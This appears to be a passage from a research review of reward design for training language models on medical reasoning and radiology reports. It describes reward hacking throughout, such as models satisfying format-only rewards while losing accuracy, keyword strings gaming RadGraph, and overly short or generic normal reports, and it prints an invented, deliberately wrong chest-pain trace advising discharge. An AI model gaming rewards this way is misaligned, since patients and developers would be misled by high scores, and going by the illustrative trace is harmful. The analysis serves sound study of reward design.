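Accuracy improved, so the higher score reflects a real improvement. But the faithfulness score rose by 0.126 while the share of unsupported findings fell by only 0.006. The gain seems to come mainly from the model identifying real diseases it used to miss. The reward worked for a team that wants fewer missed diseases, but it did little to remove invented findings. About half of the diseases a description raises still have no support in the radiologist's report.

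## Rewards for the form of reasoning

Structural proxies score the form of a text and ignore its meaning. They take little compute and always give the same text the same score, so they avoid the noise in an LLM judge's ratings. But a text can get the highest possible score even if every statement in it is wrong.

### A "thinking quality" score with no medical content

Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, tried several rewards while training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on multiple-choice medical questions. One reward, for "thinking quality", had three parts:

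$$R_{\text{think}} = 0.5 \times \text{length} + 0.3 \times \text{step words} + 0.2 \times \text{numbered list}$$

The first part, length, is 1 if the reasoning trace exceeds 20 characters and 0 otherwise. The second is a scaled count of words such as "first", "then", "therefore" and "finally", and the third scores numbered lists. A separate penalty discourages repetition.

Suppose a patient has crushing chest pain, raised troponin (a protein that damaged heart muscle releases) and ST elevation (a change in the heart tracing that often means a blocked artery). Together these suggest a heart attack. The table shows scores for three invented reasoning traces, assuming that four step words are enough for full marks on the second part.

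| Trace | Length | Step words | Numbered list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The answer must be B." | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "Raised troponin and ST elevation indicate a heart attack; the patient needs emergency treatment." | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "1. First, crushing chest pain and a raised troponin suggest acid reflux. 2. Then, the ST elevation on the ECG confirms a healthy heart. 3. Therefore, the patient needs no further tests. 4. Finally, discharge with an antacid is safe." | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

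The third trace gets full marks, although every step is wrong and following it could kill the patient. It would still score 0.85 if four step words earned only half the marks for that part. The correct trace scores no higher than the first, which contains no reasoning.

The length part has almost no effect on training. Nearly every trace exceeds 20 characters and earns the same 0.5, which cancels out within each group. Only the step words and lists distinguish one trace from another.

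Kansal and Jha also sampled only two texts per question. In a group of two, the standardised advantages are +1 and −1 whenever the rewards differ even slightly. So if both answers are right or both are wrong, and the traces are otherwise equal, one extra "therefore" can produce as large an advantage as a right answer has over a wrong one.

They report that the reward showed early promise for readability but "often leads to reward hacking", with chains of reasoning that accomplished little. Their accuracy figures are less conclusive, because no run combined this reward with only a correctness reward. The table shows results on 3,675 test questions. In each case except the first, reinforcement learning followed training on written examples.

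| Rewards used in reinforcement learning | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (training on examples only) | 70.86 |
| Correctness | 79.46 |
| Correctness, with a larger penalty for wrong answers | 79.54 |
| Path reward | 79.29 |
| Path reward and correctness | 68.03 |
| Path reward and correctness, with the larger penalty | 82.20 |
| Path reward, correctness, similarity to an example trace, and thinking quality | 55.21 |

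The combination of four rewards that included thinking quality did worst, 15.65 points below the model that had no reinforcement learning. But the similarity reward could have caused part of that drop, and the path reward with ordinary correctness also scored below that model. When Kansal and Jha skipped the training on examples, the same four rewards reached 68.44% with 10,000 questions, slightly better than the 67.56% for correctness alone. The scored traces show that the thinking-quality reward is easy to exploit, but these experiments don't show how much it lowers accuracy.

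### Rewarding the facts that link a question to its answer

The *path reward* in the table uses a knowledge graph, a database of medical facts in which each fact links two entities, such as a drug and a disease it may treat. A language model wrote each question from a chain of these facts, so the researchers knew which entities connected the question to its answer. The reward measures *coverage*, the share of the words naming those entities that also appear in the trace:

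$$R_{\text{path}} = \min(1.2 \times \text{coverage} + 0.3 \times \mathbb{1}[\text{at least two matches}],\ 1.5)$$

A penalty for repetition then scales the result. Unlike a count of step words, this score depends on the medical content of the case. The invented reflux trace would get little credit for using "first" and "therefore" if the chain included heart attack and blocked arteries.

The path reward still checks only whether the words appear, not whether the trace relates them correctly. A list of the right entities could earn the full path reward, and copying the question could earn part of it, because the question may name part of the chain. The path reward can also outweigh correctness. In the best-performing version, a right answer earned 0.1 and a wrong one −1, so a wrong answer with full coverage earns 0.5 in total, while a right answer with no coverage earns 0.1.

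Adding the path reward to the version with the larger penalty raised accuracy by 2.66 points, probably because traces that mention the connecting facts are more likely to reach the right answer. Traces that resembled experts' explanations were also more likely to be right in Tziakouri and Menolascina's experiment. But combining the path reward with the ordinary correctness reward did much worse than using either alone, so the benefit depends heavily on the rest of the reward or varies a lot between runs.

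### Perfect format and almost no right answers

A small open experiment from 2026 shows what can happen when a model is rewarded only for form. The experiment used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion parameters, on 100 grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset, sampling eight answers to each. The evaluation used 50 other problems from the dataset. The prompt asked for step-by-step working and a final answer inside tags. Accuracy was the share of responses whose last number was the right answer.

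| Reward | Format compliance, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Format only | 0.438 → 1.000 | 0.228 → 0.025 |
| Accuracy only | 0.390 → 0.062 | 0.258 → 0.335 |
| 0.7 × accuracy + 0.3 × format | 0.390 → 0.838 | 0.258 → 0.325 |

With the format reward, most of the loss of accuracy came early. By step 20, accuracy had fallen to 0.060 and compliance had reached 0.967. Any number inside the tags earned the full reward, so training did nothing to preserve the working that leads to the right number. Once nearly every sample complied, the rewards within a group were equal and the advantages were close to zero, so training also provided no signal to restore accuracy.

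Each reward was tested in only one run, on a very small model, and larger models may be less fragile. But the choice of 50 problems can't explain a fall as large as the one from 0.228 to 0.025. This is also a clear case of reward hacking, because the score reached its maximum while the model lost most of an ability.

The combined reward improved both measures. A right answer without tags earned 0.7 and a wrong answer with tags earned 0.3, so a right answer always earned more than a wrong one, whatever its format. *Clinical-R1* similarly gave a small reward for structure compared with its reward for the right choice.

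Rewarding correctness more than format doesn't help if the model never gets an answer right. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning with small budgets, describes runs in which the format reward climbs to 1 while accuracy stays near 0. When the problems are too hard for the model, it can earn only the format reward. The average reward still rises, so the run looks as if it is working.

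### Longer medical explanations with no test of accuracy

Mishra, Awasthi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models*, left correctness out of the reward on purpose. They wanted a small model to write fuller explanations, and trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with PPO on 2,000 medical prompts. For an answer with n words, u of them different, the reward was

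$$R = \min\left(\frac{n}{50}, 1\right) + \frac{u}{n} + 0.3 \times \mathbb{1}[\text{has . ! or ?}] - 0.3 \times \mathbb{1}[n < 5]$$

with a minimum of 0.01. The first term rewards length up to 50 words, the second varied vocabulary and the third punctuation that ends a sentence. The last term penalises very short answers.

The invented reflux trace has 40 words if the list numbers count, and 37 of them are different. It earns 0.8 + 0.925 + 0.3, or about 2.03 out of a possible 2.3. The correct trace has 14 words, all different, and earns 0.28 + 1 + 0.3 = 1.58. Like the "thinking quality" reward, this formula scores the dangerous answer higher, although the only feature the two share is that they favor longer text.

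On 100 prompts kept out of training, the average answer grew from 34.2 to 62.8 tokens and from 2.1 to 4.6 sentences, and its vocabulary became more varied. The average reward during training rose to about 0.5, but under the published formula a ten-word sentence with no repeated words earns 1.5. Either many outputs during training were empty or the code differed from the formula.

Some of the longer answers may well be more useful. When asked about chest pain after exercise, the trained model listed several possible causes and stressed when to seek emergency care, while the original gave a general warning. But Mishra and colleagues didn't test either model on a medical benchmark. They compared answers to five prompts and saw no obvious loss of factual accuracy. They also acknowledge that a long, varied and medically wrong explanation could score highly. The study therefore supports a claim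 about style but can't show whether accuracy changed.

A length reward can also accompany a reward for correct answers. Pham and Ngo (2025), in *RARL*, trained a 2-billion-parameter model on questions about medical images. They gave up to 1 point for accuracy, 1 for correct tags, and 0.001 per token up to a maximum of 1. An extra 100 tokens earns 0.1, which still determines the update when responses have the same accuracy and format scores.

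They compared this model with one that they had fine-tuned on examples. On their own test set of 150 cases, GPT-4o mini accepted the new model's reasoning slightly more often (68.91% versus 67.57%) and its final answer less often (61.49% versus 64.86%). Gemini 1.5 Flash showed the same pattern. The test set was too small to establish that reasoning improved while accuracy fell, since the gaps amount to about two and five cases. Human raters preferred the new model on both measures. On VQA-RAD, a public set of radiology questions, accuracy as judged by GPT-4o mini rose from 26.16% to 43.90%, so the length reward didn't prevent a large gain there.

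Limiting the reward for length reduces the incentive to pad. *Breaking Failure Cascades* (2026), on medical image questions, penalizes traces whose number of reasoning steps falls outside an acceptable range, and the penalty grows with the distance from that range. A minimum length can also work without visible padding. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model for writing at least three lines of reasoning on GSM8K. The trained model averaged 6.13 lines, so it wasn't writing just enough to collect the reward. It also had no incentive to pad its reasoning past the minimum, because lines beyond the third earned nothing extra.

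### Penalties for skipping the reasoning

Developers can also subtract points for forms they don't want. Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, targeted two habits in models that answer medical questions. In one, the model states its answer inside the reasoning tags without giving any reasoning. In the other, it writes its reasoning before the tags, against the instructions. Their reward is

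$$R = R_{\text{answer}} - 0.5 \times P_{\text{no reasoning}} - 0.3 \times P_{\text{outside tags}}$$

The answer term is 1 for a right answer in the correct format, 0 for a wrong answer in the correct format, and −1 for a wrong answer in the wrong format. A small language model measures how closely the reasoning resembles phrases such as "the correct answer is", and the first penalty equals that similarity when it is above a threshold. The second penalty is a fixed amount, applied when too many words come before the reasoning tags.

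The researchers trained two 3-billion-parameter models on 1,000 questions from MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, and tested them on 200 others. They also used 200 health questions from another benchmark, MMLU-Pro. The violation rate is the share of responses that show either habit.

| Model and test | Measure | Untrained | Trained without penalties | Trained with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
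| Llama, MedQA | Accuracy | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| | Violation rate | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Llama, MMLU-Pro | Accuracy | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| | Violation rate | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Qwen, MedQA | Accuracy | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| | Violation rate | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| Qwen, MMLU-Pro | Accuracy | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| | Violation rate | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.20 |

The penalties clearly reduced violations in the Qwen model. In the Llama model, violations fell on MedQA but rose slightly on the unfamiliar questions. The penalties had no clear effect on accuracy. With 200 questions, a difference in accuracy of less than about 0.1 between two models could plausibly be due to chance, and all the differences between the last two columns are smaller than that.

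The violation rate also comes from the two checks that supplied the penalties, so it doesn't measure whether the reasoning improved. In a separate comparison using several thresholds, the share of responses with reasoning outside the tags fell from 13% to 2%. Even without the penalties, at most 1% of responses gave an answer without reasoning, so most of the change was in where the model put its text. The invented reflux trace would probably avoid both penalties, since it contains reasoning and could be placed inside the tags.

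To assess the reasoning, Tarek and Beheshti had GPT-4o and MedGemma-4B, a smaller medical model, rate Llama's responses to 50 questions. The correlation between the two judges' scores for reasoning quality was 0.055 for the model trained with penalties and −0.11 for the model trained without them (1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none). The judges agreed more on accuracy, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.62, respectively.

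The judges' scores for format had a correlation of only 0.02, even though a program could check format exactly. This may be because nearly all responses got the same score, which leaves little variation to compare. But these ratings are no evidence that the penalties improved the reasoning. If one judge's scores were used as a reward for reasoning quality, the other judge's scores might not improve at all.

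In a survey of 15 people, respondents favoured the model trained with penalties over the untrained model. A single question covered both format and clarity, and the comparison included all the other effects of training, so the survey can't isolate the effect of the penalties either.

### What a fixed format is good for

Despite these weaknesses, developers have good reasons to require a format. A program can grade only the answers it can find, so a model that stops marking its answers appears to lose its ability. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2% during training. The share of responses with an answer in the required form fell from 90.0% to 10.9%, which accounts for the whole loss. Accuracy among those answers rose from 55.6% to 65.7%, but the later figure comes from only about 35 answers, so it is weak evidence that the model kept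 its legal ability.

The opposite error is to mistake better formatting for better accuracy. In another run of the small GSM8K experiment, the reward counted a right answer only if it was inside the tags. This score rose from 0.100 to 0.270, but compliance with the format also rose, from 0.417 to 0.890. Among tagged answers, the share that was right rose only from 24% to 30%. If that share had stayed at 24%, the better formatting alone would have raised the score to about 0.21, accounting for roughly two-thirds of the gain.

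Verma recommends having the model put its answer in a fixed place, having the grading program extract no answer if that place is empty, and comparing answers by value, so that 1/2 matches 0.5. In one of his evaluations, a 512-token limit cut off the trained model's reasoning before it reached the answer. The grading program extracted an intermediate number instead, which made the model look broken. When Verma raised the limit, turned off the model's long reasoning mode, and used strict extraction, the trained model scored 90.5%, compared with 89.5% for the model it started from.

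Tags also make the reasoning easier to inspect. Kansal and Jha's path reward, for example, requires the start and end of the reasoning to be identifiable. A more detailed format can help readers too. *G-CARL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to explain medical reports to patients and rewarded a four-step outline in its reasoning. Adding this reward to those for factual claims and for meeting the patient's needs raised the overall score from 1.810 to 1.829. Expression contributed 0.013 of this gain and medical accuracy 0.006. The gain is small and comes from an LLM judge, but most of it is in expression, which a reward for organisation might be expected to improve.

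### Format as a condition that earns nothing

Verma's remedy for runs that learn only the format is to make it a condition for other rewards:

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{format valid}] \times R_{\text{correct}}$$

A wrong answer earns 0 however well it is presented, as with Tziakouri and Menolascina's multiplied reward. A right answer earns a reward only if its format is correct, so the reward also encourages the correct format. Some systems for chest X-ray reports also check format first.

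*Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) applied the same idea to office tasks, where the policy had to produce files such as spreadsheets and Word documents. A language model scored the content against a rubric. Without a check on the files, the policy could save plain text under a Word file name and still earn partial credit. In one training run, the reward collapsed after step 40 and the policy's outputs became much more random. When invalid files earned zero, training was stable and the reward rose steadily.

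If the model rarely meets a strict condition, most groups receive no reward and provide no training signal. *MedAD-R1* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduced this risk by first training its model on examples in the required format. It then gave format, answer correctness and reasoning a third of the total weight each, but counted the reasoning score only when the answer was right. A well-formatted answer could therefore receive at most 1/3 if it was wrong and at least 2/3 if it was right. These equal weights worked better than weights dominated by format.

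A strict condition can also reject correct answers. In the GSM8K study that rewarded three lines of reasoning, accepting answers outside the required tags raised measured accuracy by 0.012 to 0.020 in most versions, but by 0.092 in one. That version often solved the problem but put the answer in the wrong place, so those solutions would receive no reward under a strict condition.

Making format a condition removes the reward for form alone, but a model can still exploit the rest of the reward. A valid Word document that contains false statements may still score highly on the rubric.

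## Chest X-ray reports rewarded for localisation, findings and metric scores

Reasoning about an image can refer to places on that image, so a reward can depend on those locations as well as on wording. *Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning* (Musinguzi, Katumba and Mitra, 2026) applies this idea through successive conditions. A chest X-ray report earns nothing unless its format is valid, and a finding in the reasoning earns nothing unless the model has located the right part of the chest.

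### Boxes, findings and the gate between them

They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model in three stages. It first learned to write reports from 120,000 image-report pairs, then imitated 13,000 examples with a reasoning trace before the report, and finally trained with GRPO on 74,000 examples. Each trace lists regions of the chest, with a name, the coordinates of a rectangular box and a short description of what the image shows there for each region. The reference boxes and descriptions come from Chest ImaGenome, a dataset that links phrases in radiology reports to 38 anatomical regions.

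The *spatial reward* compares the model's boxes with the reference boxes, using intersection over union (IoU):

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area that both boxes cover}}{\text{area that at least one box covers}}$$

The reward is the mean IoU over all the regions in the reference, and a region that the model leaves out counts as 0. The *factual reward* is the RadGraph F1 between the model's description of a region and the reference description, so it depends on the clinical entities and relations that the two share. The total is

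$$R = R_{\text{spatial}} + \mathbb{1}[\text{IoU} > 0.25] \times R_{\text{factual}}$$

If the model describes an effusion correctly but draws the box over the wrong part of the chest, the description gets no reward. The gate is fairly lenient. If two boxes are the same size and one is shifted sideways by half its width, their IoU is 0.5 / 1.5, or 0.33, and the description counts. At a shift of 60% of the width, the IoU is exactly 0.25 and the description no longer counts.

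Format is only a condition because, when it was an added term, it was so easy to satisfy that it overshadowed the other two rewards. *DobicVLM* (2026), another system for chest X-ray reports, adds such terms together, with weights of 0.30 for correct section headings, 0.30 for the share of listed anatomical terms that the report mentions, 0.05 for length, and 0.35 for the overlap in wording between the report's conclusion and the reference conclusion. A report with the right headings and length that calls every listed structure normal earns 0.65 before its conclusion is scored, even if the patient has a collapsed lung.

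### Correct boxes with copied findings

When Musinguzi and colleagues used only the spatial reward, the model located the regions correctly but wrote identical findings for different regions. The reward didn't depend on the descriptions, so repeating one didn't lower it. The model may also need little knowledge of disease to draw good boxes, because the heart and lungs are in roughly the same place in most patients. The researchers interpret the result as reward hacking, which is right if the goal is accurate findings, but they don't report how often the model repeated findings.

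They then compared how the rewards affected the final report. In the table, BLEU-4 measures how many sequences of up to four words a report shares with the reference, and BERTScore uses a language model to compare the words' meanings. All scores are multiplied by 100.

| Rewards on the trace | RadGraph F1 | BLEU-4 | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 21.18 | 5.36 | 55.22 |
| Spatial only | 20.68 | 6.63 | 52.30 |
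| Factual only | 20.27 | 4.69 | 54.27 |
| Both, with the gate | 23.73 | 7.89 | 55.25 |

Using either reward alone lowered RadGraph F1 compared with using neither, while using both raised it by 2.55 points. Musinguzi and colleagues suggest that the factual reward alone reinforces correct phrases attached to the wrong places, which would explain why combining it with a location check worked better than using either reward alone.

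The evidence for this is thin. To save computation, the researchers ran these comparisons on a quarter of the training data, and they report one figure per version with no spread between runs. The first three versions differ by less than a point, so their order could be due to chance. The spatial reward alone scored about three points below the full reward on both RadGraph F1 and BERTScore, and slightly below the version with neither reward, though the researchers describe it as "competitive with the full reward formulation".

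The result also depends on the gate's threshold. At 0.5, RadGraph F1 was 20.21, again below the version with neither reward. The researchers attribute this to too few descriptions earning a reward early in training. At 0, the scores on all five metrics are identical to those for the factual reward alone, although the published formula would still include the spatial reward. The same run may therefore appear twice. If so, the experiment can't separate the effect of removing the gate from the effect of removing the spatial reward. The full design's advantage appears at only one of the three thresholds, which the researchers chose using the same validation set.

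RadGraph F1 is both part of the reward and the only clinical measure in the evaluation. The overlap is partial, because the reward applies it to phrases about regions and the evaluation applies it to the whole report. But a policy could still improve on both by learning wording that RadGraph's extractor recognises easily. CheXbert labels or a radiologist's count of errors would have given a more independent test.

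A separate comparison gives more support for rewarding the reasoning. RadGraph F1 was 20.4 before reinforcement learning. It rose to 21.0 when the reward covered only the final report, 23.2 when it covered only the reasoning, and 27.9 when it covered both. The model rewarded only for its reasoning tended to copy the structure of the trace into the report, for example by stating a left effusion and a right effusion separately where a radiologist would write "bilateral pleural effusion". This lowers the score although the findings are correct, so some of the gain from rewarding both parts probably comes from better summarising. Even so, the reasoning reward seems to have helped, perhaps because it checks the content of each step against a reference.

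### Keyword strings and very short reports

Using an accuracy metric as the reward doesn't rule out reward hacking, because the metric may have exploitable biases. *REVA-PO* (Guo, Tahir and Wang, 2026) illustrates this with two candidate reports for a normal chest X-ray. The reference report describes clear lungs, no effusion or pneumonia, a normal heart size and intact bones. One candidate conveys this in ordinary sentences and gets a RadGraph F1 of 0.500, while the other, a string of repeated keywords that begins "lungs lungs clear clear", gets 0.750.

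The readable report probably loses points for its synonyms, such as an unremarkable cardiac silhouette where the reference has a normal heart size. BLEU instead scores the readable report higher, at 0.167 compared with 0.029 for the keywords, because the keyword string contains few of the reference's word sequences.

One constructed pair shows that a policy could exploit the metric, but not that training would teach it to. When Guo and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with RadGraph F1 as the reward, its BLEU-4 rose slightly, from 0.118 to 0.123. BLEU-4 would have fallen sharply if the model had learned to write keyword strings. CheXpert F1, a label score like CheXbert F1 that uses an older labelling program, also rose, from 0.474 to 0.480. A model that has already learned from real reports probably almost never writes keyword strings, so GRPO has none to reinforce.

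Report length varies naturally, so a policy can find a bias towards short reports much more easily. This may have happened to Gundersen and colleagues, whose reports became very short under a RadGraph reward. An F1 score can favour short reports because leaving out a doubtful finding raises precision and may lower recall only slightly. Of their metrics, only RadGraph F1 itself improved, and they saw "strong signs of reward hacking". Three other rewards they tried, including BERTScore, improved every metric.

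A stricter version of RadGraph might be harder to exploit. Huang and colleagues propose a reward that averages three versions of the score. The simplest matches entities by their text and label, the next also checks whether they have outgoing relations, and the strictest requires the same type of relation to the same target. A list of keywords expresses few relations, so it should score lower on the stricter versions unless the extractor infers relations that the text doesn't state. Their design also rewards the regions and findings in the reasoning and the labels of the final report, and gives extra weight to rare conditions.

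Guo and colleagues rewarded BLEU-4 instead, even though it contains no medical knowledge. CheXpert F1 rose from 0.474 to 0.506 and RadGraph F1 from 0.220 to 0.246. Training had consistently collapsed early when they rewarded CheXpert F1 directly, which they attribute to how widely that score varies between samples for the same image.

To see why BLEU-4 worked, they sampled four reports for each of 2,130 images and computed the GRPO advantages under both BLEU-4 and the label score. The two advantages had the same sign for 75.6% of reports before reinforcement learning and 80.5% afterwards, so BLEU-4 usually pushed the policy in the same direction as the label score would have. The researchers argue that good wording and correct diagnoses had become more closely linked, but agreement would also rise if the trained policy's four reports were more often identical.

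### Better labels in reports that sound less like a radiologist's

Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation*, did train successfully on a label score. Their reward was the F1 between the CheXbert labels of the generated and reference reports, plus an optional term for wording:

$$R = \text{label F1} + \gamma \times \text{BLEU-2}$$

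BLEU-2 counts shared words and word pairs. The team compared training a 3-billion-parameter model on chest X-rays without the wording term, with it from the start (γ = 0.25), and with it added only in a second phase. Label F1 in the table is averaged over individual reports, so it can't be calculated exactly from the precision and recall shown.

| Reward | Precision | Recall | Label F1 | BLEU-4 |
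|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 0.441 | 0.386 | 0.385 | 0.094 |
| Label F1 only | 0.486 | 0.617 | 0.514 | 0.046 |
| Label F1 and BLEU-2 from the start | 0.481 | 0.615 | 0.510 | 0.081 |
| Label F1, then both | 0.493 | 0.614 | 0.516 | 0.097 |

Training on labels alone raised label F1 by 0.129, mostly because the model missed fewer conditions, but it halved BLEU-4. BLEU-4 can fall because of harmless rephrasing or because a report has lost details that the 14 labels don't record, such as the size and side of an effusion. The two-phase reward brought BLEU-4 back to slightly above its starting level without lowering label F1. Lu and colleagues conclude that mixing the rewards from the start forces the model to sacrifice accuracy for style. But label F1 differs by at most 0.006 between the three versions, and they report no spread, so the difference in BLEU-4 is the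 clearer finding.

Ties in label F1 may help explain why the second phase did not reduce accuracy. If all the samples for an image have the same label F1, the BLEU term determines which of these equally accurate reports GRPO reinforces, as a secondary reward should. With the full training set, Lu and colleagues found such ties in 35.5% of groups.

They used this fact to select training data. For each image, they sampled ten reports and measured how much the predicted diagnoses varied, then favoured the images with the most variation. The resulting subset was 20% of the full set, and only 16.9% of its groups were tied.

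They also changed how GRPO distributes credit within a report. Their version multiplies the advantage, which is normally the same for every token, by a larger number for tokens that strongly affect CheXbert's prediction of the diseases in the reference. They therefore used CheXbert to compute the reward, weight the tokens and measure the result.

| Method | Share of training data | Label F1 | RadGraph F1 | GREEN |
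|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 20% | 0.502 | 0.262 | 0.278 |
| Token weights and selected images | 20% | 0.516 | 0.231 | 0.258 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 100% | 0.507 | 0.246 | 0.261 |
| Token weights | 100% | 0.516 | 0.289 | 0.311 |

In the study's main result, training on a selected fifth of the data gave the same label F1 as training on the full set (0.516), but RadGraph F1 was 0.058 lower and GREEN was 0.053 lower. A team that looked only at label F1, the score it had trained on, would see no drop from using less data. With 20% of the data, the new method also scored higher than ordinary GRPO on label F1 but lower on the other two metrics. With all the data, the token weights improved all three metrics, so the method doesn't always improve labels while making other content worse.

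Two clinical metrics can move in opposite directions. *SDR* (2026) rewarded a 2-billion-parameter model using Chamfer distance, which compares two sets by matching each element to its nearest counterpart in the other set. CheXbert F1 rose from 0.705 to 0.734 while RadGraph F1 fell from 0.247 to 0.224, and both changes were larger than the reported spreads of at most 0.006. We can't tell from these figures alone whether the reports became more accurate. The model may have named more of the right conditions while getting more details wrong, or it may have worded the same details in ways that RadGraph doesn't match.

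Zhang, Malon and colleagues (2025) point out in *EditGRPO* that a policy can also do well on label rewards, on average, by writing a generic report of no abnormality, because normal chest X-rays greatly outnumber abnormal ones. Their 3-billion-parameter model often did this when they applied GRPO without first training it on examples. Its micro F1 over the 14 labels was 0.138, compared with 0.514 for a model trained only on examples. Once nearly every sample is the same generic report, training stalls, much as it did in the small mathematics experiment with a format reward.

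To fix this, they filled half of each group with edited copies of the model's own reports. A program replaced or deleted sentences that contained wrong findings, or added a missing finding from the reference. Each group then contained a better report than the generic one for GRPO to reinforce. After initial training on examples, this method reached a micro F1 of 0.559 and raised macro F1 from 0.334 to 0.367. RadGraph F1 fell from 0.294 to 0.284 even though it was part of the reward. The researchers attribute the drop to the metric's sensitivity to exact wording, which the model learns better by imitating examples.

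### A reward for each finding in a CT report

Lin, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating Anatomy-Aware Rewards via Trajectory-Integral Feedback for Volumetric Computed Tomography Analysis* that similarity to a reference should not be what is rewarded. Their system breaks a report into separate abnormalities and records each one with its organ, location, attributes such as size, the report's degree of certainty, and the supporting text. Using expert review and a consistency check, they estimate that about 98.6% of these breakdowns are acceptable.

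The reward then goes through the abnormalities in the reference one by one. If the model's report includes a matching abnormality, it earns 1 when both the location and the type of abnormality are right and 0.5 when only one of them is. It earns 0 if neither is right or the abnormality is missing. The average of these scores behaves like recall, so a policy could raise it by listing every disease it knows. The full reward therefore adds a term for false findings and another for omissions:

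$$R = \alpha\left[1 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(1 - \bar r_k)^2\right] + \gamma\left[1 - \left(\frac{FP}{M}\right)^2\right] + \bar r_K + 0.05 \times \mathbb{1}[M > 0]$$

Here K is the number of abnormalities in the reference, and r̄ₖ is the average score over the first k of them. M is the number of abnormalities the model reports, and FP is the number of those that are false. The original formula also adds a tiny constant to M to avoid division by zero. The last term is a small bonus for reporting any abnormality, which discourages the policy from calling every scan normal.

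The omission term depends on the order in which the reference lists abnormalities. Suppose the reference lists four, the model gets two fully right and misses the other two, and α is 1. If it finds the first two, the running averages are 1, 1, 0.67 and 0.5, and the term is 0.91. If it finds the last two, the averages are 0, 0, 0.33 and 0.5, and the term is 0.33. This makes sense if radiologists list the most important findings first. But in a report that goes through the organs in a fixed order, the penalty for missing a kidney cyst could depend on where the kidneys come in that order.

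The weights let a team choose which errors to reduce. In the table, precision, recall and F1 refer to the abnormalities in chest CT reports, and location accuracy measures whether the model located them correctly. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Precision | Recall | F1 | Location accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 34.59 | 12.85 | 18.73 | 67.99 |
| GRPO with RadGraph | 35.39 | 19.73 | 25.32 | 57.29 |
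| GRPO with ROUGE | 37.18 | 24.81 | 29.74 | 64.55 |
| GRPO with a language-model reward | 38.18 | 28.64 | 32.73 | 68.91 |
| Full reward, α = 0.4 and γ = 1 | 46.34 | 31.07 | 36.96 | 71.62 |
| Full reward, α = 1 and γ = 0.4 | 34.27 | 41.45 | 37.32 | 69.51 |
| Full reward, α = 1 and γ = 1 | 40.93 | 37.80 | 39.11 | 70.23 |

Lin and colleagues claim that rewards based on surface similarity, among which they count RadGraph as well as word-overlap measures such as ROUGE, drive policies away from clinical facts. They call this "mechanistic divergence". Their main evidence is a ranking test. They altered between zero and five abnormalities in real reports and checked how often each metric put a pair of altered reports in the right order, which guessing would do half the time. BLEU, ROUGE and another word-overlap metric ordered roughly 65% to 75% of pairs correctly, RadGraph less than 80%, and the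 new fact-based F1 more than 90%.

The training results support a weaker claim, that similarity rewards helped the policy report more abnormalities correctly, but less than the fact-based reward did. Every similarity reward raised F1 above that of the model trained only on examples, and ROUGE raised it by 11 points. However, location accuracy fell by more than 10 points with RadGraph and by about 3 with ROUGE, so some of the additional abnormalities were probably reported in the wrong place.

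The size of the fact-based reward's advantage is also uncertain because the same system of abnormalities defines both the reward and the F1 score. The ranking test favours this reward too, since the researchers altered the kind of unit that it counts. ROUGE, which the reward didn't use, provides a partial check. With the full reward, ROUGE rose from 37.09 to 42.18 on one set of CT scans, but on another it fell from 31.75 to 29.04 while F1 rose from 17.65 to 30.47. On the second set, the model seems to have found more abnormalities while using wording further from the radiologists'. Lu and colleagues' label reward produced similar results.

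Lin and colleagues and Guo and colleagues disagree more in their arguments than in their results. In both studies, a reward for word overlap (BLEU-4 in Guo and colleagues' case) improved clinical accuracy, and a RadGraph reward improved it less. They disagree mainly about whether a detailed clinical reward can do better than word overlap. Guo and colleagues' direct use of CheXpert F1 failed, but that reward has only 14 labels per report and gives no partial credit for location, so its failure is weak evidence about a reward that scores each abnormality.

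### Several clinical metrics in one reward

If each metric has a different weakness, a policy that exploits one may lose points on another. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning*, built the reward for their system, UniRG-CXR, on this principle. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model on reports from four public collections of chest X-rays and then applied GRPO in two steps. The reward in the first step was

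$$R = 0.370 \times \text{BERTScore} + 0.253 \times \text{SembScore} + 0.377 \times \text{RadGraph F1}$$

SembScore compares the CheXbert labels of the two reports. The weights come from RadCliQ, a composite metric fitted to radiologists' judgments. RadCliQ also includes BLEU, but its weight is 0. Shortening a report so that RadGraph F1 rises by 0.05 adds about 0.019 to the reward. If BERTScore also falls by 0.06, that subtracts about 0.022, so the shorter report gets a lower reward overall.

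The second step added half of 1 / (errors + 1) to the reward, where "errors" is the number of clinical errors found by CheXprompt, a metric that uses a language model. Removing the only error in a report raises this fraction from 0.5 to 1, while going from five errors to four raises it by 0.03. The reward therefore gives the most incentive to fix reports that are already nearly correct. A penalty for departing from the first step's policy helped preserve the earlier gains.

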